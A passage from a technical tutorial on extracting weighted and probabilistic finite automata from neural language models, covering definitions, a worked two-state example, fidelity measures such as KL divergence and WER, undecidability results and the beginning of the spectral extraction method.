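# Extracting weighted and probabilistic finite automata from neural language models

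## Language models, weighted automata and the queries a network can answer

A neural language model is a network that gives a probability to each symbol that might come next after any sequence of symbols. The symbols may be letters, words, or word fragments called tokens. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string, so the network defines a probability for every string. But nobody can read that distribution off the network's parameters, and even a simple question about it, such as how likely a string is to have an odd number of a's, has no direct answer.

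A weighted finite automaton can also assign probabilities to strings, but its parts are far simpler. It has a finite number of states, connected by arrows labelled with symbols and numbers. Automaton extraction builds an automaton from a trained network so that the two give nearly the same probabilities. One can then inspect the automaton, compare it with others and calculate with it exactly. Most of the methods were developed for recurrent neural networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and pass a list of real numbers, the hidden vector, from each step to the next. Work on transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, came later.

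### From next-symbol probabilities to string probabilities

Take a finite alphabet, say the letters a and b, and add one extra symbol, stop (the literature usually writes EOS, for "end of sequence"). For every prefix x the model supplies a distribution p(· | x) over the alphabet plus stop. The probability of the complete string x1 x2 … xn is then

P(x1 … xn) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · … · p(xn | x1 … xn−1) · p(stop | x1 … xn).

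Without the last factor, the product is the probability that a string begins with x1 … xn, which is usually much larger than the probability that the string is exactly x1 … xn.

The values P(x) over all finite strings can add up to less than 1, even though each next-symbol distribution sums to 1. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. At the start, and after any a, the model gives probability 0.7 to a, 0.2 to b and 0.1 to stopping. After a b, it gives probability 1 to another b, so a string that contains a b never ends. The only finite strings with positive probability are therefore those without a b, and their probabilities sum to 0.1 + 0.07 + 0.049 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3. The other 2/3 goes to infinite strings. A model whose finite strings have total probability 1 is usually called "tight", and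 *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) reserves the name "language model" for tight models.

Du and colleagues show that a stop probability above zero after every prefix is neither necessary nor sufficient for tightness, so the zero after b does not by itself keep the model from being tight. A model that can stop only at every second position, with probability 0.1 each time, is tight. They also build a recurrent network over the single letter a whose stop probability after n letters is 1/(e^n + 1). This is always positive, but it shrinks so fast that the probabilities of the finite strings sum to only about 0.702. If the stop probability shrinks like 1/n instead, the total is 1, because the stop probabilities then add up to infinity. In general, a model is tight if its stop probability at each position t is at least f(t), whatever the prefix contains, and f(1) + f(2) + … diverges.

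Most networks that anyone would extract from are therefore tight. In a transformer of fixed depth, the final vectors stay within a bounded region however long the input grows, so the stop probability never drops below some positive constant, and the model is tight. The same argument covers recurrent networks with bounded activation functions such as tanh. Recurrent networks with the unbounded ReLU activation can leak, as the 0.702 example does. The guarantee is weak in practice, since a model with a stop probability of one in a billion at every step is also tight.

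### Weighted, probabilistic and deterministic automata

A weighted finite automaton (WFA) with n states consists of a row vector α of n initial weights, an n-by-n matrix A_σ for each symbol σ, and a column vector β of n final weights. Its value on a string is the product

f(x1 x2 … xk) = α · A_x1 · A_x2 · … · A_xk · β.

Entry (i, j) of A_σ is the weight on the arrow from state i to state j labelled σ. *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* (Eyraud and Ayache, 2021) also gives an equivalent description in terms of paths. The weight of a path is the product of the weights on its arrows, the initial weight of its first state and the final weight of its last state, and f assigns each string the sum of the weights of all paths that spell it. The automaton's weights may be any real numbers, including negative ones, so f is not necessarily a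 probability.

A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) is a WFA whose weights all lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy two kinds of sum:

Σ_i α_i = 1, and β_i + Σ_σ Σ_j A_σ(i, j) = 1 for every state i.

Such a machine can be run as a random process. It starts in a state drawn according to α, and at each state it either stops, with probability β_i, or emits a symbol and moves on. The definition in *Rational stochastic languages*, by Denis and Esposito, also requires that every state be reachable and have some path to a stop. This excludes traps like the b state above, and the values of a PFA then always sum to 1. Several paths may spell the same string, so knowing the string may not be enough to determine which state the machine is in.

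(The name has a second use. In Michael Rabin's older "probabilistic automata" the letters come from outside and the probabilities govern only the move to the next state. Agarwal (2026), in *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata*, separates the two as reactive and generative models. Extraction from language models needs the generative kind.)

In a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) there is one initial state, and each state has at most one outgoing arrow per symbol. A prefix then leads to exactly one state. If δ(q, σ) is the state that σ leads to from q, and π(q, ·) is the distribution over the next symbol or stop at q, then

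P(x1 … xn) = π(q0, x1) · π(q1, x2) · … · π(qn−1, xn) · π(qn, stop), with qi = δ(qi−1, xi).

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, prefer PDFAs partly because each step takes two table lookups instead of the matrix multiplication a WFA needs.

The hidden Markov model (HMM) has long been a standard tool in speech recognition and biology. Its states are hidden from the observer. In state i it emits a symbol σ with probability O_i(σ) and moves to state j with probability T_ij. To generate finite strings, the model also needs a stopping probability e_i for each state. Setting A_σ(i, j) = (1 − e_i) · O_i(σ) · T_ij and β_i = e_i turns the HMM into a PFA. Denis and Esposito note that the two formalisms have the same expressive power, so results about the distributions of PFAs also apply to those of HMMs.

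### The two-state example

A PDFA with two states, over the symbols a and b, is small enough to check by hand. It starts in q0.

| State | a | b | stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q0 | 0.5, go to q1 | 0.3, stay in q0 | 0.2 |
| q1 | 0.2, go to q0 | 0.4, stay in q1 | 0.4 |

Each a switches the state and each b leaves it unchanged, so the machine is in q0 when the number of a's so far is even and in q1 when it is odd. As a WFA, the machine has α = (1, 0) and β = (0.2, 0.4). The matrix A_a has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0), and A_b has rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). The two ways of computing agree on four example strings.

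| String | By path | By matrix product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| empty | 0.2 | (1, 0) · β = 0.2 |
| a | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | (1, 0) · A_a · β = (0, 0.5) · β = 0.2 |
| aa | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 | (0, 0.5) · A_a · β = (0.1, 0) · β = 0.02 |
| ab | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 | (0, 0.5) · A_b · β = (0, 0.2) · β = 0.08 |

The matrix form is useful for questions about infinitely many strings at once. Let A = A_a + A_b, with rows (0.3, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4). The total over all strings of all lengths is α(I + A + A² + …)β = α(I − A)⁻¹β, where I is the identity matrix. Du and colleagues use this same formula to test finite-state models for leaks. The first row of (I − A)⁻¹ is (1.875, 1.5625), which gives the average number of visits to each state. Multiplying by the stop probabilities gives 1.875 × 0.2 = 0.375 for strings that end in q0 and 1.5625 × 0.4 = 0.625 for strings that end in q1. These sum to 1, so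 the model does not leak, and a string from this distribution has an odd number of a's with probability exactly 0.625. The average length is 1.875 + 1.5625 − 1 = 2.4375 symbols.

### Which class contains which

The probability distributions over strings that PDFAs can produce are a proper subset of those that PFAs can produce, which are a proper subset of those that WFAs can produce. A short proof by example shows that each inclusion is strict.

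Denis and Esposito give a mixture over the single letter a that a PFA can represent but a PDFA cannot. A two-state PFA generates it by choosing one of its states at the start, each with probability 1/2, and staying there. At each step, it stops with probability 1/2 in the first state or 3/4 in the second, and otherwise emits an a. The longer the string gets, the more likely it is that the PFA chose the first state, so the probability of stopping falls from 0.625 at the start to about 0.583 after one a and 0.55 after two, and continues towards 0.5 without ever repeating. Each PDFA state has one stop probability, so a PDFA would need a new state for every length. In general, a PDFA exists exactly when the prefixes leave only finitely many different distributions over the rest of the string.

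A WFA can compute some distributions that no PFA can. One example gives each string over a and b the probability d² / (2 · 4^length), where d is the number of a's minus the number of b's. These values are never negative and sum to 1. A WFA with three states can compute them by keeping track of 1, d and d², since reading an a changes d² to d² + 2d + 1 and reading a b changes it to d² − 2d + 1, where the −2 is a negative weight. No PFA can produce this distribution, because a PFA has no negative weights. In any automaton without negative weights, the strings with positive value form a regular language, meaning one that an ordinary finite automaton can recognise. Here the strings with positive value are those with unequal numbers of a's and b's, and they do not form a regular language.

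Negative weights can also reduce the number of states needed when a PFA does exist. Denis, Esposito and Habrard, in *Learning rational stochastic languages*, describe a family of three-state WFAs over one letter whose values halve with each symbol and also oscillate, because the transition matrix contains a rotation by some angle. Three real numbers are enough to store the phase of the oscillation, but a PFA has to use states to track it. If the angle is one hundredth of a full turn, there are distributions in the family for which every PFA has at least 100 states. If the angle is an irrational fraction of a turn, no PFA can represent them.

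Apparently, only negative weights take a WFA beyond a PFA. Agarwal proves that a WFA with non-negative weights, no useless states and a finite total value over all strings can be converted into a PFA with the same number of states, which gives the original values divided by their total. The construction defines d(q) as the total value of all strings that start from state q, and multiplies the weight of each arrow from q to q′ by d(q′)/d(q). These factors cancel along any path once the initial and final weights are adjusted to match. The construction breaks down with signed weights, and even having the outgoing and final weights at each state sum to 1 no longer ensures that the values are probabilities. For example, a single state with initial weight 1, a loop of weight 2 on a and final weight −1 meets this condition, since 2 − 1 = 1, but gives the strings a and aa the values −2 and −4.

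The drawback of this extra power is that a WFA may not define a probability distribution. Denis and Esposito prove that no algorithm can decide, for every WFA with rational weights, whether it does. Checking that the values sum to 1 takes polynomial time, but checking whether some string, perhaps a very long one, has a negative value is undecidable. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) restates the result for an equivalent kind of machine with registers, and observes that requiring non-negative weights reduces expressive power.

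This matters for extraction because an extracted automaton's weights are estimates, each with some error. Denis and colleagues point out that arbitrarily small changes to a WFA that defines a distribution may produce one that gives negative values, or whose values have no finite sum. Weiss and colleagues raise a similar problem with the spectral method, the main procedure that produces WFAs. Its output may not define a distribution even when the network does. A PDFA always defines a distribution if every state has a path to a stop, and it is easy to trace on a diagram. However, it may need many more states than a WFA, or infinitely many, to match the same network.

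### Reasons for wanting the automaton

One reason to extract an automaton is that it allows exact calculations, such as the 0.625 above. With a network, one could only estimate the probability of an odd number of a's by sampling many strings.

Extracted automata are also useful for verification. Denis and Esposito give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two WFAs agree on every string. If they disagree, it returns a string on which they differ, no longer than the sum of their numbers of states. By contrast, Eyraud and Ayache cite a 2017 result by Chen and colleagues that equivalence is undecidable even for single-layer recurrent networks with ReLU activations and rational weights. A property proved of the automaton carries over to the network only as far as the two agree, so a proof about the automaton is only about as reliable a guide to the network as the evidence that they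 match closely.

People also hope that an extracted automaton will help explain the network. A person can study a list of states and arrows if it is small enough, and can see at a glance that the two-state example tracks parity. But Eyraud and Ayache remark that the PDFAs Weiss and colleagues extract can have thousands of states, and it is hard to see how anyone would read those.

Reducing the memory and time needed for inference is the use with the clearest practical record. In *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021) describe phone keyboards, which have limited memory and must respond quickly. The developer trains a recurrent network by federated learning, so that individual typing data never goes to a central server, then converts the network to a WFA on the server and runs only the WFA on the phone. They also favor WFAs because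 they combine well with other automata. For example, a developer building a voice interface for setting alarms can write the permitted phrases as an unweighted automaton and take the weights from a general language model.

### What one can obtain from the network

Which extraction method is possible depends on what the network's owner, or the interface to it, lets the user see.

| Access | What the user gets | Family of methods |
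| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples | Strings that the network generated | State merging; n-gram models and other fixed automata with weights from counts |
| String probabilities | P(x) for any complete string x the user chooses | Spectral extraction |
| Next-symbol distributions or logits | p(· \| x) for any prefix x the user chooses | Query learning of PDFAs |
| Hidden vectors | The network's internal numbers after each prefix | Clustering or partition of the vectors into states |

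Samples are the weakest of these. In the two-state example, the string aa has probability 0.02, so it appears about 20 times in 1,000 sampled strings, give or take 4 or 5. One string probability query returns exactly 0.02. Every number a sample-based method uses has this sampling noise. Weiss and colleagues mention one such method that requires about 13 million samples for a PDFA with two states and two symbols, the size of the example here. That is presumably the number needed for its guarantee, and more than an easy target would take.

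A string probability query treats the network as a black box that maps a complete string to a number. Eyraud and Ayache put these numbers in a Hankel matrix, whose rows stand for prefixes and columns for suffixes, and compute a WFA from it. Their method does not depend on how the network computes the numbers, so it applies to anything that computes a function on strings.

A next-symbol query returns the whole distribution over the next symbol after a prefix. It is at least as informative as a query for a string's probability, since the user can compute the probability of a string with n symbols from n + 1 next-symbol queries. Computing p(a | x) from string probabilities alone is harder, because it requires dividing the probability that a string begins with xa by the probability that it begins with x, and each of these is a sum over infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues build their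 PDFAs from next-symbol probabilities, which also stay large enough to use on long strings, where P(x) approaches zero.

Some interfaces return logits, the scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities. A logit equals the logarithm of the probability plus a constant that all the symbols share. After the prefix a in the two-state example, the symbol a has probability 0.2 while b and stop have 0.4 each, so the logit of b exceeds that of a by ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the constant is. One can recover the full distribution from the logits of all the symbols, but a subset gives only the ratios between the probabilities of the symbols in it.

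Algorithms that learn by queries also need an equivalence query, which checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if it doesn't, returns a string on which they differ. No network can answer this query, so in practice the person running the extraction searches for such a string and accepts the automaton if the search finds none.

Reading hidden vectors requires access to the inside of the network. They are natural to examine in a recurrent network, which has one vector after each symbol much as a PDFA has one state, although the number of vectors it can reach may be unbounded. A transformer attends to the whole prefix at every step and has no single vector that corresponds to a state. Weiss and colleagues say that their query method also applies to transformers, but that the analogy with PDFAs then no longer holds.

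### Early history

Stephen Kleene introduced finite automata in a 1956 paper about the "nerve nets" of McCulloch and Pitts, an early kind of neural network. Researchers began extracting automata from networks around 1990. Cleeremans and colleagues (1989) clustered the hidden vectors of a recurrent network and found the states of the automaton that had generated its training data. Giles and colleagues (1992) turned such observations into a procedure for building automata, though these only accepted or rejected strings.

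Peter Tiño and Vladimir Vojtek introduced probabilities into automaton extraction in 1997, when they extracted what they called stochastic machines from recurrent networks. According to Suresh and colleagues, Tiño and Vojtek's method divided the continuous space of hidden vectors into a finite number of regions and estimated the transition probabilities between them from the network. The otherwise thorough survey by Eyraud and Ayache starts its account of extraction from language models fourteen years later, with work in speech recognition. Deoras and colleagues (2011) sampled sentences from a recurrent network and fitted an n-gram model to them, and Lecorvé and Motlíček (2012) clustered hidden vectors to obtain a weighted automaton. Methods that query the network from outside followed in 2018 and 2019, with the first version of Eyraud and Ayache's spectral extraction, a method for WFAs by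 Okudono and colleagues that also uses the hidden vectors, and the PDFA algorithm of Weiss and colleagues.

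## Measuring how closely an automaton matches a language model

No standard measure exists for how well an extracted automaton matches its network. In *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, Marzouk (2020) raises this problem for automata that only accept or reject strings, and attributes it partly to people extracting them for different purposes. Automata with probabilities allow even more measures, which can rank the same two automata differently.

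Below, P is the network's distribution over strings and A is the automaton's. The two-state example can stand in for the network, which lets us compute most quantities exactly. The automaton being tested has a single state, so it ignores parity and assigns probability 0.35 to *a*, 0.35 to *b* and 0.3 to stopping after every prefix.

### KL divergence and perplexity

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the network's own strings, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

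KL(P ‖ A) = Σ_x P(x) · ln(P(x) / A(x)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence between two distributions is zero only if they agree on every string. Both P(x) and A(x) are products of next-symbol probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over positions. The divergence per string is therefore the sum, over all prefixes, of the probability of reaching the prefix times the KL divergence between the two next-symbol distributions there. In the example only the state matters. At q0 the divergence is

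0.5 ln(0.5/0.35) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.35) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.051,

and at q1 the same calculation gives about 0.057. An average string visits q0 1.875 times and q1 1.5625 times, which makes about 0.184 nats per string. Dividing by the 3.4375 predictions in an average string (the stop counts as one) gives 0.054 nats per symbol.

Better weights would barely reduce the divergence, because nearly all of it comes from the missing second state. The best one-state automaton generates each symbol as often as the network does on average (0.364, 0.345 and 0.291), and its divergence is still 0.183.

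The divergence per token can make a large mismatch look small. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, which is a factor of about 22,000 in the probability of the text.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per symbol that a model gives to the test strings. On strings from the two-state example, the example has perplexity 2.83 and the one-state automaton has perplexity 2.99. The ratio, 1.055, is the exponential of the per-symbol KL divergence. Most of the 2.99 comes from the network's own uncertainty, so an automaton's perplexity is a poor measure of the match unless it is compared with the network's perplexity on the same strings.

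Both measures fail on some automata. If the automaton gives probability zero to any string that the network can produce, however rare, the divergence is infinite. A network with a softmax output (the usual function for turning scores into probabilities) never gives exactly zero, so a single missing arrow is enough to make the divergence infinite. If the automaton gives a string a negative value, its logarithm is undefined. Weiss and colleagues leave out perplexity because the spectral method can produce such automata. Both measures also require the automaton's values to sum to 1. Doubling the initial weight of the one-state automaton doubles all its values and lowers the computed divergence by ln 2, from 0.184 to −0.509, so it would appear to fit better than a perfect match, which has a divergence of 0. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language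 Recognizers*, make the related point that comparing models fairly by perplexity requires knowing how much total probability each gives to finite strings.

### Distances between string probabilities

Three other measures compare P(x) and A(x) directly, without logarithms, so they also work for automata with negative values or zeros:

L1 = Σ_x |P(x) − A(x)|, L2 = √(Σ_x (P(x) − A(x))²), largest pointwise error = max_x |P(x) − A(x)|.

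For the one-state automaton they are roughly 0.55, 0.158 and 0.1. The largest error is on the empty string, which has probability 0.2 under the network and 0.3 under the automaton.

The L1 distance has the most useful interpretation. When both models are distributions, half the L1 distance is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of strings. For example, the one-state automaton gives the set of strings with an odd number of a's a probability of 0.35, while the network gives it 0.625. This difference of 0.275 is almost the largest for any set.

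L2 and the largest pointwise error depend mostly on a few short, probable strings. In natural language hardly any complete text has a noticeable probability. If the network's most likely string has probability one in a million, an automaton that gives zero to every string has a largest pointwise error of one in a million, and its L2 distance is at most 0.001. (Some guarantees for the spectral method use a further measure, the spectral norm of a difference between Hankel matrices.)

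The same distances also apply to the next-symbol distributions after a prefix. Weiss and colleagues use "total variation" for the largest gap on any single symbol, which is a weaker measure than the usual one. Both equal 0.15 in either state of the example. But suppose the network spreads its probability evenly over half of a 10,000-token vocabulary, and the automaton spreads its probability evenly over the other half. Then no token's probability differs by more than 0.0002, but the usual total variation distance is 1.

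### Agreement on the predicted symbols

Word error rate (WER), as used in extraction, is the share of prefixes after which the automaton's most likely next symbol differs from the network's. It depends only on the top symbol. An automaton that copies the two-state example but changes the weights at q0 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a WER of zero, although its divergence at q0 is 1.28 nats, 25 times that of the one-state automaton. When symbols are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can also change the WER. The one-state automaton gives a and b equal weight, so such a change decides which one it predicts. If it predicts a, it is wrong only at q1, and its WER is 0.455. If it predicts b, it is wrong at q0, and its WER is 0.545, provided that the network's own tie at q1, between b and stop, also goes to b.

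Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) looks at the top k symbols. Let a_1, …, a_k be the automaton's ranking after a prefix x and b_1, …, b_k the network's. Then

NDCG_k = [Σ_i P(a_i | x) / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ_i P(b_i | x) / log₂(i + 1)],

averaged over prefixes. Suppose the one-state automaton ranks a first and b second. At q1 its score for k = 2 is (0.2 + 0.4/1.585) / (0.4 + 0.4/1.585) ≈ 0.69, and at q0 it is 1, so the average is 0.86. The automaton's probabilities enter only through the order they produce.

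NDCG scores also tend to be high for poor automata. With all three symbols included, reversing the right order at q0 still scores 0.81. Weiss and colleagues' results show the same effect on trained networks. For one data set from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol of a sequence, a first run of their algorithm returned a one-state automaton, which makes the same prediction after every prefix but still scored 0.891. For a language that depends on the parity of two symbols, an n-gram model, which uses only the last few symbols, scored 0.991 while getting 18.9% of the top predictions wrong. On another SPiCe data set, the extracted PDFA did better on WER (0.084 to 0.096) but the n-gram model did better on NDCG (0.991 to 0.987). It seems sensible to report the score of a one-state automaton next to any NDCG figure.

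### The choice of test strings

All these measures except the largest pointwise error, L1 and L2 average over test strings, and the source of those strings can reverse which of two automata scores better. The table compares two candidates for the two-state example by their average next-symbol KL divergence, in nats per prediction. The first has ten states. It is exact after every prefix of up to four symbols and uses the one-state weights after longer prefixes. The second tracks parity after prefixes of any length, but its weights are inaccurate (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 at q0; 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 at q1).

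| Test strings | Exact for four symbols | Right states, poor weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples from the network | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| Uniform random strings of 20 symbols | 0.041 | 0.029 |

Only about 16% of the strings the network generates reach a fifth symbol, so the first candidate's lack of memory rarely matters on them. It does matter, however, after most prefixes of random 20-symbol strings.

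Sampling test strings from the network weights each error by how often the network would generate the string where it occurs, and only with these samples does the average equal the KL divergence defined above. Uniform random strings are better at exposing a failure of long-range memory, but a trained network may behave erratically on strings unlike its training data, and the test then penalizes the automaton for not reproducing noise. Strings from the data show how well the automaton would perform in the network's intended use.

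Eyraud and Ayache test on 1,000 strings from the data and 1,000 sampled from the network. They consider the sampled strings more relevant to extraction because the network gives them high probability. It gives high probability to strings from the data only if it learned well.

### Fidelity to the network and fit to the data

An automaton can fit the data well without closely matching the network. Suppose the training data came from the one-state source, but the network learned a parity pattern that the source lacks and now behaves like the two-state example. The one-state automaton fits the data perfectly but is 0.184 nats per string away from the network. An exact copy of the network has perfect fidelity but is 0.183 nats per string away from the data. Someone studying what the network does needs the copy, including its errors, but the one-state automaton is a better choice as a small model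 for a phone keyboard.

WER comes in two versions for this reason. The ordinary version compares the model's top prediction with the symbol that actually comes next in the data. Even an exact copy of the two-state example has a WER of 0.55, because the most likely symbol occurs only 50% of the time at q0 and 40% at q1. Eyraud and Ayache's version, WER-D, compares the model's top prediction with the network's, so the copy scores zero. They did not tune each network to its data set and welcomed the uneven results, because a faithful automaton should be as good or as bad as the network it comes from.

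### What no algorithm can compute

Computing the exact distance between a network and an automaton would be better, but for some classes of network, no procedure can do this.

Chen and colleagues' proof that the equivalence of two recurrent networks is undecidable assumes one hidden layer, ReLU activations, rational weights and a softmax output. The network must give a next-symbol distribution after each symbol, with no extra time to compute. The proof relies on a construction by Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in which such a network can run any computer program, one step per input symbol, by storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values.

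Such a network over the single letter a can give a and stop equal scores at every step except the one at which the program halts, where the score of stop is higher by 1. If the program never halts, the network stops with probability 1/2 at every step, so the string of n a's has probability 1/2^(n+1). If the program halts, the stop probability at that step is e/(e + 1), about 0.73. An algorithm that could tell whether the network has the distribution 1/2^(n+1) could therefore tell whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

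Equivalence between two networks is therefore undecidable, because the second can be a trivial network that always stops with probability 1/2. A PDFA with one state defines the same distribution as this trivial network, and *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) concludes that equivalence between a network of this class and a PDFA, a PFA or a WFA is also undecidable. It follows that no algorithm can compute any distance exactly for all such pairs, because a distance is zero if and only if the two are equivalent. Equivalence remains undecidable for tight networks, whose finite strings have total probability 1. The stop probability in the construction above never drops below 1/2, so the network is tight whether or not the program halts. *Recurrent Neural Language Models and Weighted Automata* (Marzouk and de la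 Higuera, 2021) states the result for tight networks.

Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem solvable in principle, but Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that deciding whether a ReLU network and a PDFA agree on all strings of up to m symbols is EXP-hard. The input includes m in binary, so a limit of a billion takes only 30 digits to write, while the program inside the network may run for a billion steps.

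Marzouk and de la Higuera show that, given a tight network with any computable activation function, a PFA and a threshold c, it is decidable whether any string has |P(x) − A(x)| > c. The procedure goes through the strings in order of length until it finds one with a large enough gap, or until the strings so far have total probability at least 1 − c under both models. In the second case, every remaining string has probability at most c under each model, so no later gap can exceed c. For the one-state automaton and c = 0.15, the procedure checks at most the 63 strings of up to five symbols and finds no gap above c. One can therefore test whether the largest error exceeds any given positive threshold, but can never confirm that it is zero. The search can also take extremely long. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of a tight network's size bounds the length of its most probable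 string.

With a length limit added, the threshold question is NP-hard. The proof starts from a logical formula with n variables and k clauses and treats each n-bit string as an assignment of true or false to the variables. The PFA picks a clause at random, reads the bits, and then stops with probability 0.8 if they satisfy the clause and 0.2 if not. The network ignores its input, giving each bit probability 0.4 and stop 0.2 at every step. On an n-bit string, the gap between the two models' probabilities is 0.6 × 0.4^n times the share of clauses satisfied, and longer strings have smaller gaps. The largest gap reaches 0.6 × 0.4^n only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so checking whether it does determines whether the formula can be true.

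This network has no memory and could be replaced by a one-state PDFA, so the difficulty comes entirely from the many paths in the PFA. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that the result therefore extends to LSTMs and GRUs, the gated recurrent networks common in practice, and to networks with finite precision. The result does not show that comparing a network with a PDFA is hard.

The undecidability results, by contrast, hold only for hidden values of unlimited precision. A recurrent network with 400 hidden units of 32 bits each has at most 2^12,800 different hidden vectors, so it is in principle an enormous PDFA. Equivalence is then decidable, but checking it this way is impractically slow. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence is undecidable with sigmoid or tanh activations, and none of these proofs covers transformers.

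### What sampling can establish

These theorems rule out a method that gives an exact answer for every network in a class. One can still estimate a distance for a particular network, because an average over the strings it generates requires only samples of those strings and the probabilities both models assign to them.

To estimate the KL divergence, one samples strings from the network and averages ln(P(x)/A(x)). In the worked example, this log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.60 nats, so 1,000 strings give the true value of 0.184 to within about 0.037, with 95% confidence. Next-symbol queries allow a more precise estimate, in which one adds the full KL divergence between the network's and the automaton's next-symbol distributions at each position, instead of the log-ratio of the sampled symbol. The expected value is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 0.14 and the margin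 to less than 0.01.

For a score that always lies between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong top predictions in each string, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds for any network. With n independent strings and confidence 1 − δ, the margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 0.043 for 1,000 strings at 95% confidence. Here n must count strings, not prefixes, because prefixes of the same string are not independent. If the automaton and the network never disagree on 1,000 strings, then with 95% confidence, less than about 0.3% of the strings the network produces contain a disagreement.

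The KL divergence has no such general guarantee. Suppose one string in 10,000 has a log-ratio of 1,000 nats. That string adds 0.1 nats to the divergence, but a sample of 1,000 strings has a 90% chance of missing it. Setting a minimum for the automaton's next-symbol probabilities reduces the problem by bounding the divergence at each prefix. If the minimum is 0.001, the bound is ln 1000, about 6.9 nats.

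Sampling can even answer the threshold question about the largest pointwise error, provided that the automaton is also a distribution and c is not too small. If the two models' probabilities for a string differ by more than c, at least one model gives it probability above c. If such a string exists for c = 0.01, drawing 300 strings from each model will include it with probability at least 95%. This fails in the NP-hardness proof because the differences are too small. With 50 variables they are below 10⁻²⁰, so one would need more than 10²⁰ samples. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* develops a formal test for the related question of whether samples come from a given distribution.

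### Distances between two known automata

When both models are automata, some of the distances can be computed exactly, as with the 0.184 nats above. For two PDFAs, one adds up the next-symbol divergences at each pair of states, weighted by the expected number of visits to that pair. This method does not work for PFAs in general, because the probability of a string is a sum over paths, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into one term per symbol.

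L2 is easier, and its formula also covers WFAs with negative weights, as long as the sums converge. Its square equals Σ P(x)² − 2 Σ P(x)A(x) + Σ A(x)², and each of the three sums is the total value of a product automaton, whose states are pairs of states and whose weights are products. For the first sum, let S0 and S1 be the totals starting from q0 and q1. Then

S0 = 0.2² + 0.3² · S0 + 0.5² · S1 and S1 = 0.4² + 0.2² · S0 + 0.4² · S1,

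which gives S0 ≈ 0.09756. The other two sums are 0.09585 and 0.11921, so the squared distance is 0.02507 and L2 is 0.158. L1 and the largest pointwise error have no formula of this kind, because absolute values and maxima do not multiply along a path. For PFAs, the clause construction above shows that the largest error is NP-hard to find even when the other automaton has a single state.

Testing whether two automata are equal is fast. Besides the algorithm of Denis and Esposito for WFAs, Chen and colleagues cite one for deterministic weighted automata that takes time proportional to the alphabet size times the cube of the total number of states. A researcher can therefore extract two automata from the same network with different settings and compare them exactly. If their L2 distance is 0.01, then by the triangle inequality their distances from the network differ by at most 0.01, although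 those distances can only be estimated.

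## Extracting a weighted automaton from string probabilities by the spectral method

The spectral method uses linear algebra to turn a table of string probabilities into a weighted finite automaton, without training or search. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang introduced it in 2009, and Bailly, Denis and Ralaivola did so independently the same year. Both groups used it to learn automata from samples, so they estimated the probabilities in the table from counts. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, used the same algebra but filled the table by querying a trained network, which removes the sampling noise.

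### The Hankel matrix and its rank

The Hankel matrix H of a function f on strings has a row for every prefix u and a column for every suffix v, with entries H(u, v) = f(uv). It is infinite and very repetitive. For example, f(ab) appears in the rows for the empty string, for a and for ab.

Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that some WFA computes f if and only if H has finite rank. They also proved that the smallest such WFA has n states, where n is the rank of H (the number of linearly independent rows).

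One half of the proof splits a string into a prefix u and a suffix v. If an n-state WFA computes f, then f(uv) = (α · A_u) · (A_v · β), where A_u is the product of the matrices along u, and A_v is defined likewise. The first factor is a row vector of length n that depends only on u, and the second is a column vector of length n that depends only on v. H is therefore the product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows, so its rank is at most n.

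For the other half, suppose that H has rank n. The row of u lists the values of all continuations of u, and n coordinates are enough to describe any row. Appending a symbol σ to u gives a new row whose entry at v is the old row's entry at σv. Selecting entries this way is a linear operation, and it is the same for every u. A_σ is the n-by-n matrix of this operation in the n coordinates. The coordinates of the empty prefix's row give α, and β maps a row's coordinates to its entry in the empty suffix's column.

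The theorem also explains why a WFA can be smaller than a PDFA. A PDFA requires that there be only finitely many distinct rows once each is rescaled to sum to 1, while a WFA only requires the rows to lie in a finite-dimensional space, which can contain infinitely many different rows.

### The algorithm

Only a finite block of H is ever available. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes, both including the empty string. Together they are the "basis".
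2. Query the network for f(uv) for every chosen prefix u and suffix v, which fills the block H. For each symbol σ, query f(uσv) as well, which fills a shifted block H_σ of the same size.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition H = U D Vᵀ, which writes H as a sum of rank-1 matrices, each weighted by a singular value. Keep the r largest singular values and set P = U_r D_r and S = V_rᵀ. The product PS is the matrix of rank r closest to H in squared error.
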